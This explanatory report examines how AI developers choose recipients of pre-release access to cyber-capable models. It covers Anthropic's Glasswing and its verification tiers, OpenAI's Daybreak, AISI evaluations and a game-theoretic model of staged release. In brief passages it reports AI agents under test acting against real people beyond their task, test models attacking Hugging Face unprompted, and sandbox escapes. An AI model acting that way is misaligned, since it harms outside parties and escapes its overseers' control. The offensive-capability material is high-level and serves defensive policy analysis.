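# Who should get a powerful AI model before its release: criteria for defenders of critical infrastructure and democratic institutions

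## What pre-release access is and why someone has to choose

Pre-release access means that an AI developer lets chosen organisations or people, the recipients, use a model before it is generally available. The practice became a matter of public safety in 2026, when some models became so good at breaking into computer systems that their developers did not want to release them to everyone at once. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview. It gave several dozen organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Someone had to choose those organisations. The next group may need to include power grid operators, hospitals and election offices, and whoever selects the recipients will have to justify both their choices and their exclusions.

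### How a flaw becomes an attack or a repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Many begin as ordinary mistakes. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Its networking code checked where a range of data ended but not where it began. This was harmless by itself, but combined with a second mistake nearby, it let an outsider crash the machine remotely, and nobody noticed for 27 years. An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that makes use of a vulnerability. Some exploits only crash a machine, as one for the OpenBSD flaw would, while others take full control of it.

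Someone who finds the flaw and wants it fixed reports it privately to the maintainer, the company or volunteers who look after the software. The maintainer confirms the report, writes a patch (a change to the software that removes the vulnerability) and publishes it, usually with a public identifier for the flaw. Every user then has to install the patch. Until they do, they are more exposed than before, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out where the vulnerability was. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research in which attacks on a vulnerability could rise by several orders of magnitude after its disclosure.

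Someone hostile who finds a vulnerability keeps it secret and uses it to attack. Google's threat researchers define a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers use before a fix exists, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Their review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Even after somebody detects such an attack, the flaw stays open for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34, according to figures Mosk cites. The much higher mean suggests that a minority stay open for a very long time.

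Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any flaw that the software's developers did not know about. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its early-access programme, refers to thousands of zero-days in this sense, which attackers may never have exploited.

Flaws of this kind already mattered a good deal before Mythos Preview existed. Verizon's 2026 annual study of data breaches covered incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that in that study, exploiting a vulnerability overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network for the first time in the study's 19 years.

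### Why one model speeds up both sides

A tool is dual-use when it is useful for both defence and attack. A model that finds vulnerabilities is dual-use in a fairly strict sense, because the same output serves both purposes. Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and let it work without further help. The model read the code, formed guesses about where it might fail, and ran the program to test them. It then either reported nothing or produced a bug report with a demonstration exploit and the steps to reproduce it. A maintainer can use that report to confirm and fix the flaw, and it is just as useful to an attacker who wants to exploit it.

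The price is low, too. About a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old one.

But an attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, whereas a defender still has to check the report, write a fix that breaks nothing else, ship it, and get people to install it. Anthropic had professional reviewers check the most serious reports before passing them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Publishing a fix can also help attackers target people who haven't installed it yet. Mythos Preview could build exploits from just a flaw's public identifier and the record of the code change that fixed it, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

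Carlini and colleagues think defenders will eventually have the advantage. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program large amounts of random input to see what makes it fail. Some people feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now also routinely used to protect open-source software. Carlini and colleagues worry about the transition. A head start, a period when defenders have a capability that attackers lack, would let defenders work through some of the backlog first.

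### Testing, previewing and preparing

Developers hand out unreleased models for at least three purposes, and the right recipients differ for each.

In safety testing, outside specialists check a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, received Mythos Preview for this purpose. Testing needs only a few recipients with the right skills and well-isolated computers, and even they can make mistakes. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in summer 2026 after AI agents under test acted against real people outside the limits of their task (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

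In a commercial preview, selected customers try an unfinished product, and the developer gets feedback, publicity and perhaps a contract. The developer can pick whomever it likes, because a customer who has to wait loses little.

Defensive preparation is different in that respect. Recipients use the model to remove vulnerabilities from software they own or maintain before attackers have a similar model. An organization that is left out may stay open to attack, and the people who suffer may be patients or voters who have never heard of the model. Choosing recipients for defensive preparation therefore requires criteria that a developer would not need for ordinary sales.

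In practice the purposes overlap. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for its defensive programme, and also published the prices that participants would pay afterwards. The purposes were easier to tell apart in the American government in April 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was reportedly testing Mythos Preview and the National Security Agency (NSA) was using it, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, had no access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, but neither a briefing nor another department's test results would let CISA search systems for flaws.

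### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. According to Anthropic, the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, so any developer pursuing those improvements may produce a model with the same ability.

Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times, though on a test setup without some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for a serious exploit in the evening and had one by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,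 2026) gives this skill at building exploits as one of the primary reasons for choosing a limited programme over a general release.

These figures come from the company that makes the model, and Sam Altman, the head of its competitor OpenAI, called the publicity "fear-based marketing", so AISI's tests carry more weight. The first set, reported in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, consisted of capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any at that level.

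Because such exercises test one skill at a time and a real intrusion requires many in sequence, AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

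However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but declined to say whether it could beat a well-defended one. That limit may be less reassuring than it sounds, because many clinics and town halls presumably have small, weakly defended networks.

Later tests removed some of the doubt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview solved the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and also solved a second network that the earlier version had failed to solve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger protections and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models, with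 their safeguards switched off for the test, took over the network in every completed run. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Zorz also lists caveats. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to the intrusion. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real organisations. Even so, the test at least partly answers the question AISI left open in April, whether such models could get past serious defences. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post entitled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

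### Why the answer cannot be everyone or no one

If Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, attackers and defenders would have received it at the same time, and attackers would have had less left to do than defenders. Anthropic already knew that some of its customers were hostile. In 2025 it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets, with the AI handling most of the operation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*).

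Releasing a model with safeguards that detect and block dangerous requests does not remove the need to choose who gets access. In April Anthropic said it still had to make progress on such safeguards, and even improved ones hinder legitimate security work. By October Anthropic was offering vetted professionals its models with fewer blocks, so someone still had to decide who qualified.

Withholding the model from everyone would not remove the danger, because the vulnerabilities are already in the software and other developers were close behind. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also catching up. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though it cautioned that this does not predict whether open-weight models will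 match the latest jumps. Even so, if a developer withholds its model from defenders, they cannot use it during whatever time remains before others have similar models.

Defenders without early access would be less unprepared than the starkest version of the argument implies. Carlini and colleagues found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, and they urge defenders without early access to start with such models. AISI spent two weeks searching its own research platform with a range of frontier models and fixed several flaws, including a cloud misconfiguration that let an intruder impersonate other users. When a developer withholds a stronger model, defenders lose the chance to find the flaws that only that model finds, and some software has many of them. Mozilla said it had identified and patched 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with a preview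 of Mythos.

So some defenders should have access, but it is hard to decide how many. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview without permission on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly guessed where the model was located. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that they had not used it for attacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the recipient companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely.

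A simple calculation illustrates Lindner's point. If each recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak among *n* recipients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that is about 40% for 50 recipients and about 70% for 120. The 1% is invented, and real recipients are neither equally careful nor independent of one another, so the only reliable conclusion is that small risks add up quickly. The Mythos episode supports Lindner's point less well than it appears to, because the way in was through one of Anthropic's own vendors, not a recipient, and a shorter list might have changed nothing.

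Misuse by a recipient is a separate risk from leakage, and stricter passwords would do little to prevent it. An organisation may pass every security check and then use the model to attack someone else's systems.

Anyone who has to make this decision, or judge it afterwards, faces five questions:

1. **Whether to stage the release at all.** Delay makes sense only if the model gives attackers something they cannot already get, and if defenders can use the time.
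2. **Whom to rank first.** A browser maker's patch can protect everyone who installs it, while a hospital mostly protects itself, but a hospital may also have nobody else to protect it.
3. **Whom to exclude.** "Defender" is a role, and an organisation can combine it with attacking others. The NSA, for example, both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones.
4. **On what terms.** Recipients need to know which systems they may examine, which of their staff may log in, and what they must do with a flaw they find in someone else's product.
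5. **Under whose authority.** Anthropic chose the first recipients itself. When it then proposed to add about 70 companies, the White House objected, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. Officials cited possible misuse and the computing infrastructure that a wider rollout would require, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). It is far from obvious which of the two should have had the last word.

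## How Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen recipients so far

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to choose recipients on a large scale, and they started with opposite approaches. Anthropic drew up a short list of organisations and announced it once the work was under way. OpenAI published qualifying criteria, let any defender apply, and argued that a developer should not pick defenders at all. By December 2026 the two programmes had become similar, though in one respect each had taken the other's original position.

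### Project Glasswing: a list drawn up by the developer

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners. Nine are technology companies: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the network equipment maker Cisco; and Apple. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic says the partners' systems make up a very large share of the world's potential targets for cyberattacks. Many of the partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks, so Anthropic had made its first choices before other organisations could ask to be considered.

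More than 40 further organisations received access to search their own software and open-source code. Anthropic did not name them, and said only that they "build or maintain critical software infrastructure", a description that fits thousands of organisations. Only open-source maintainers could apply for access, through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security bodies to help maintainers cope, compared with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The donation is small by comparison if checking and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, though recipients could also use the credits to write fixes.

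All eleven named partners have their headquarters in the United States, and none of them runs a power grid, a water system or a hospital. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, but any list of the makers of the world's most widely used software would include them. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic chose these three out of favouritism or because their software is so widely used, since its announcement gives no ranking method and doesn't list the candidates it turned down.

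The second round corrected some of this. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first had largely missed. Many were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code lots of other organisations rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

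This time Anthropic said what the recipients had in common: a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the closest either announcement comes to a criterion, and its merit is that it is based on the consequences of an attack rather than the recipient's reputation.

The threshold is still hard to apply because Anthropic did not explain how it counts the people affected. A broken payment network might inconvenience 100 million people for an afternoon, while a flaw in a hospital device might kill a few hundred, yet a ranking by headcount alone would put the payment network first. The word "most" also means that an unknown number of recipients were chosen on other grounds. Finally, such a high threshold favors suppliers with customers in many countries. The grid operator of a country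 with ten million people could never reach it, however badly an attack would hurt that country.

Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, which was sensible given that outsiders had got into Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic did not disclose the requirements or name the 150. Withholding the names is defensible, because thieves could use a public list of recipients to work out where to look for the model. That reason doesn't justify withholding the requirements or the method of counting people, which applicants need to prepare and critics need to judge.

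The two rounds together included roughly 200 organisations. In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

### Trusted Access for Cyber: a test that anyone may apply to pass

OpenAI had started two months before Glasswing, with a less alarming model. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) accompanied the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. A request to find vulnerabilities looks the same whether it comes from a system's owner or an attacker, so OpenAI chose to check the person instead of the request. Users who proved their identity would meet fewer refusals, and teams that needed more access could express interest in an invitation-only level.

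On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would extend its own trusted-access scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says access should depend on clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, which OpenAI wanted to automate over time. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The post does not mention Glasswing, but that sentence seems to allude to it.

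Two days later OpenAI named some of the organisations taking part, and the list looked a lot like Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names seventeen, all American companies. Eight are banks or investment firms, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and BlackRock. Five (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. OpenAI described the firms as already world-renowned for their security, which is nearly the opposite of choosing by need. But these organisations had publicly signed up to support the scheme, so the list probably over-represents famous names. OpenAI also gave grants to four much smaller security firms, from a fund of $10 million in credits.

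OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example of how the access levels differed in May. A user asked for a program that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix worked. GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards refused. On a verified account, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user then asked to run the exploit against a live website, the model refused on the verified account too. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a small set of approved defenders, built the live attack, which it tried out on a test service. OpenAI had trained this first preview mainly to refuse less, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

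Also in May, OpenAI began calling its range of cyber products Daybreak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*. Trusted Access became the rules for access to them. In August OpenAI split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cyber work.

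Blue and Red differ greatly for some tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, complied 1.5% of the time with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, complied 95.0% of the time. The test measured how often the models complied, not how often they succeeded. Blue does help with more routine work such as analysing malware, but a defender who needs to prove that a serious flaw is exploitable needs Red.

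Red is not really a test open to anyone, because an organisation that wants it has to contact its OpenAI account representative, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An outside firm may check that the business is what it claims to be, and OpenAI then does its own checks of "eligibility and suitability". OpenAI says it considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. That criterion is reasonable but not objective, and a water company that protects one town will do badly on it. OpenAI states that buying its products does not guarantee access. In August it described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organisations, but by late November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

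### Astra and its unnamed testers

OpenAI's principle came under more strain in September, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Astra was the first model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy that ties safeguards to dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

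OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It restricted advanced cyber work for longer. Astra refuses such work for most users, and at first only a small group of "alpha testers" could use the model for it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the group consisted of people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies already in the trusted access programme. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that OpenAI declined to name them. Five months earlier, OpenAI had objected to central decisions about who may defend themselves, but it now made such a decision itself, in private. It had some reason to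 be careful, because in July models it was testing had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and OpenAI did not find out for a week.

OpenAI said that wider access would come through Daybreak Blue, but by late November it had come only in part. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue loosens Astra's safeguards only for users whose organisation also holds Red approval. A hospital with Blue alone could use Astra, but with the same cyber safeguards as any other customer. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra is available only with Red approval, and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, requires a further approval on top of Red.

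### Paying for defenders who have little

Passing a test does little for an organisation that cannot afford the model or has nobody to run it. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a programme for such organisations, which OpenAI announced on the day of Astra's release. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, and aimed to have recipients use the subsidised access within six months. The programme gives priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It covers the United States first and partner countries later.

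That order of priority nearly reverses OpenAI's April list, which named firms well known for their security. OpenAI was now looking for defenders with heavy responsibilities and little money. It also started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat warnings and other support among thousands of American public organisations. The pilot would train an initial group of public-sector and water-system staff.

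Much of the billion is access to OpenAI's own product, at a value that OpenAI sets, so it is worth less than the same sum in cash. The announcement does not say how much will go on training and engineers, which a small utility may need more than the model. Being on the priority list also does not secure a place. OpenAI warns on its credit request form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access.

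OpenAI's clearest rule followed a week later. Under an agreement with the US government's purchasing agency, every verified federal, state, local or tribal government body gets approval for Daybreak Blue at half price (see OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026)). A county official can tell from the rule alone whether the county qualifies. But the rule covers only American governments, and Blue on its own leaves Astra's safeguards in place. Governments can request Red, at full price. The rule also applies regardless of what a government body does, so a sheriff's office qualifies as readily as a water department.

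### Anthropic adopts a test of its own

Anthropic, meanwhile, was moving towards OpenAI's original idea. Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026) reported that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its newest models, then cleared Mythos 5 for trusted defenders. In August Anthropic offered Mythos 5's cyber abilities through security companies' products and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

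The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and opened the combined programme to applications, as announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program already gave vetted professionals Anthropic's ordinary models with fewer blocks. Before the merger, only some vetted American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

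There are three tiers. The higher ones are for red teams, people who attack an organisation's systems with its permission in order to find weak points. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as they stood at the start of December, with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | How approval works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity check, description of the work, basic account security. Target: two days |
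| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Documents proving experience and good security. Target: two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government. No target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Reviewing code, responding to attacks, testing patches | Identity or business check, then OpenAI's review |
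| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations, usually through an account representative | Authorised test attacks, advanced research into vulnerabilities | Separate decision by OpenAI, and another for GPT-6 Cyber |

All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos 5.2, released in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the company found it better than its predecessor at discovering vulnerabilities. In April, only about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model, but an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can now apply for Mythos 5.2 and expect an answer in about two days.

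Anthropic began with a closed list but now lets verified individuals use its strongest cyber model with some safeguards loosened. OpenAI, which began with an open test, reserves the equivalent for organisations with Red. The comparison isn't exact, because Defense Access does not cover writing exploits or testing other people's defences. Still, a defender without connections would now probably do better with Anthropic.

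Anthropic has also changed what recipients get. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. Verified defenders now get a version that refuses less, as OpenAI customers with Red do, rather than a model months before everyone else. They would lose much of their advantage over an attacker who found a way around Fable's safeguards.

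Organisations already in Glasswing move into Specialized Access, the top tier of the new system, and need no new approval for current models. New applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough by itself. Many Glasswing members may well meet that standard, but Anthropic has not asked them to show it.

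Anthropic became more open about refusals for a while. The October version of its help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, listed the reasons why an organisation might not get access, including work that isn't mainly defensive, an identity Anthropic cannot confirm, and a legal environment in which someone could divert the model or compel the recipient to hand over access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The December version gives much more detail on which documents to provide but leaves out the reasons for refusal. In it, Anthropic tells rejected applicants that they may reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

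On 8 October Anthropic added a scheme for infrastructure operators that may never apply themselves. *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which supplies models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure such as power grids and water utilities. The eleven founding partners include Dragos and Nozomi Networks, which specialise in industrial systems, the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation, and consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC. Another partner, Booz Allen Hamilton, does much of its business with American military and intelligence agencies, a customer base of the kind that Anthropic had just said called for more caution. That caution did not rule out such firms, but Anthropic has not published its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how it was applied.

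The most recent expansion of access, on 30 November, again favoured the United States. Verified American public-sector security teams can now use Mythos 5.2 in a version of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

### What each design gets wrong

A closed list has advantages in an emergency. Anthropic could begin within weeks, with recipients whose patches reach billions of devices, and a small group is easier to watch. The drawback is that outsiders cannot correct its mistakes. A hospital group missing from Glasswing in April had no way of knowing whether Anthropic had rejected it or never considered it. Lists also tend to start with organisations the developer already deals with, which for an American AI company are mostly large American firms. Anthropic seems to have noticed the gap, since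 in June it added the sectors and countries it had missed. But that took eight weeks, a long time when Anthropic itself expected other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

With an open test, a hospital that the developer overlooked can still apply. But the test relies on credentials, which can admit applicants who shouldn't get access and exclude some who should.

These requirements can keep out good defenders. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team needs evidence of a serious security programme, which can be a certificate from an outside audit, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least a year. The team also needs certified staff, published work or a past test report. A large bank has all of this on file, but a regional water company usually has none of it. Anthropic does let infrastructure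 operators point to their sector's security rules instead, and suggests that organisations relying on outside testers have the testing firm apply. From 15 December, even the lowest tier requires phishing-resistant login and bans long-lived access keys. These measures are good practice, but they add work for an organisation with one IT employee.

Getting credentials also takes time that a defender under attack doesn't have. When Hugging Face fought off the intrusion in July, it turned to Anthropic's models, which refused to help because the work looked like hacking. According to Forlini, Hugging Face said this forced it to use an open-source Chinese model instead. Even a decision in two days would come too late for a company in that position, so defenders need to get verified before an attack.

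Credentials can also let attackers in. They show an applicant's identity and skill, but a skilled attacker has much the same skills as a skilled tester. A security firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A firm that sells attack tools could earn one by reporting a minor flaw and keeping the valuable ones to itself. Anthropic does not promise to approve everyone with the right paperwork, and both companies monitor use. OpenAI acknowledges on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

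Neither design does much to help a small clinic or town hall outside the United States. Such an organization falls short of Glasswing's threshold of 100 million people, and its location rules it out of OpenAI's subsidies until the company's partner countries are in place. It could apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but it may have no one who could use either. Anthropic's October scheme seems more promising because a specialist firm would do the work and the organization would need no credentials of its own. How soon it got help might then depend on whether it was already a customer of Deloitte or Dragos, and on who paid for the computing. When Sabin reported on the plan, Anthropic had not specified who would pay.

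## Deciding whether to stage a release and for how long

A developer has to decide whether to stage a release before deciding who gets early access. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that restricting access delays useful products, makes the developer's claims harder to check, and creates a gap between organisations that have the tool and those that don't. Staging gives defenders a head start, but that outweighs these drawbacks only if it lasts long enough for them to complete some defensive work.

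### A game with three players

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the decision as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The developer moves first. It can choose a window of *W* weeks, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one, or an embargo, which leaves both with the previous model. A window of zero weeks is an ordinary public release. The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three vulnerabilities for 48 weeks.

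The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then use it every week. Once a patch ships, the attacker can also take the shortcut of building an exploit from it. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it uses. The table gives the chances for two successive Anthropic models.

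| Step | Who takes it | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Both | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Build an exploit | Attacker | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Build an exploit from a published patch | Attacker | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a patch | Defender | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Test the patch | Defender | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Shipping a tested patch takes one more week and always works.

If the attacker uses an exploit in a given week, the damage is *d* × (1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage when nobody has installed the patch and *c* is coverage, the share of users who have installed it. Landolt and colleagues set *d* to 1. Coverage rises by 0.11 each week after the patch ships, until it reaches 1. Full coverage therefore takes about nine weeks, and an attack three weeks after the patch ships still does two-thirds of the damage it would have done with no patch installed.

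The developer chooses the delay, *W* weeks, that maximizes *u*(*W*) − *k* × *W*. Here *u*(*W*) is the defender's welfare, which is negative because it counts the expected damage and a small penalty for each step the defender takes. The term *k* × *W* is the harm from delay. With *k* set at 0.05 per week, each week of delay counts as one-twentieth as harmful as a week's attack on an unpatched flaw.

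To find the best window, Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the final week, calculating each side's best strategy in every possible situation. They repeat this for every value of *W* and pick the one with the highest payoff.

### Why the gap matters more than the level

A step with a chance *p* of succeeding each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so we can convert the rates into rough timetables. When both sides use Opus 4.6, the attacker has an exploit after 11.7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after 13.2. Upgrading both to Mythos Preview saves the defender three weeks and the attacker more than four and a half, which doubles the attacker's lead to about three weeks. If only the defender upgrades, the patch ships after 10.2 weeks, a week and a half before the attacker is ready. These estimates leave out the attacker's shortcut, but they show why giving everyone a better model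 may not help. Installation takes nine weeks whichever model is used.

The full game shows the same pattern. When both sides use the same model, upgrading it from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changes the defender's welfare, from −13.79 to −13.22. Keeping the attacker one generation behind raises the defender's welfare to −9.47 and lowers the attack frequency to 0.26.

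Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's lead with later models to the defender's longer pipeline, but that explains only part of it. In the rough timetable, when both sides use GPT-4o, the defender ships a patch after 35 weeks and the attacker needs 39. The attacker becomes faster than the defender with later models because, on these estimates, exploit-building has improved more than any other step. The case for staging a future model's release would be weaker if that model were mainly better at writing and testing patches.

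For their headline result, Landolt and colleagues solved the game with 150 random sets of rates, drawn from around their estimates, for each of four successive upgrades. Early access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, with the highest share for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. For that upgrade, the median best early-access window was 12 weeks with one vulnerability. With two vulnerabilities and the central estimates, the best window was 24 weeks.

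Those percentages are less impressive than they sound. In this game, a longer window can only hold the attacker back, so early access will look good whenever the cost of delay is low. Landolt and colleagues could not base that cost on public data, so they tried a range of values and chose one for which the best window was neither zero nor the maximum. The result is good evidence that, at the chosen cost, early access is still worthwhile when the capability estimates are somewhat wrong. It doesn't show what a week of delay really costs, or whether the developer's own losses match everyone else's.

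### Testing the assumptions

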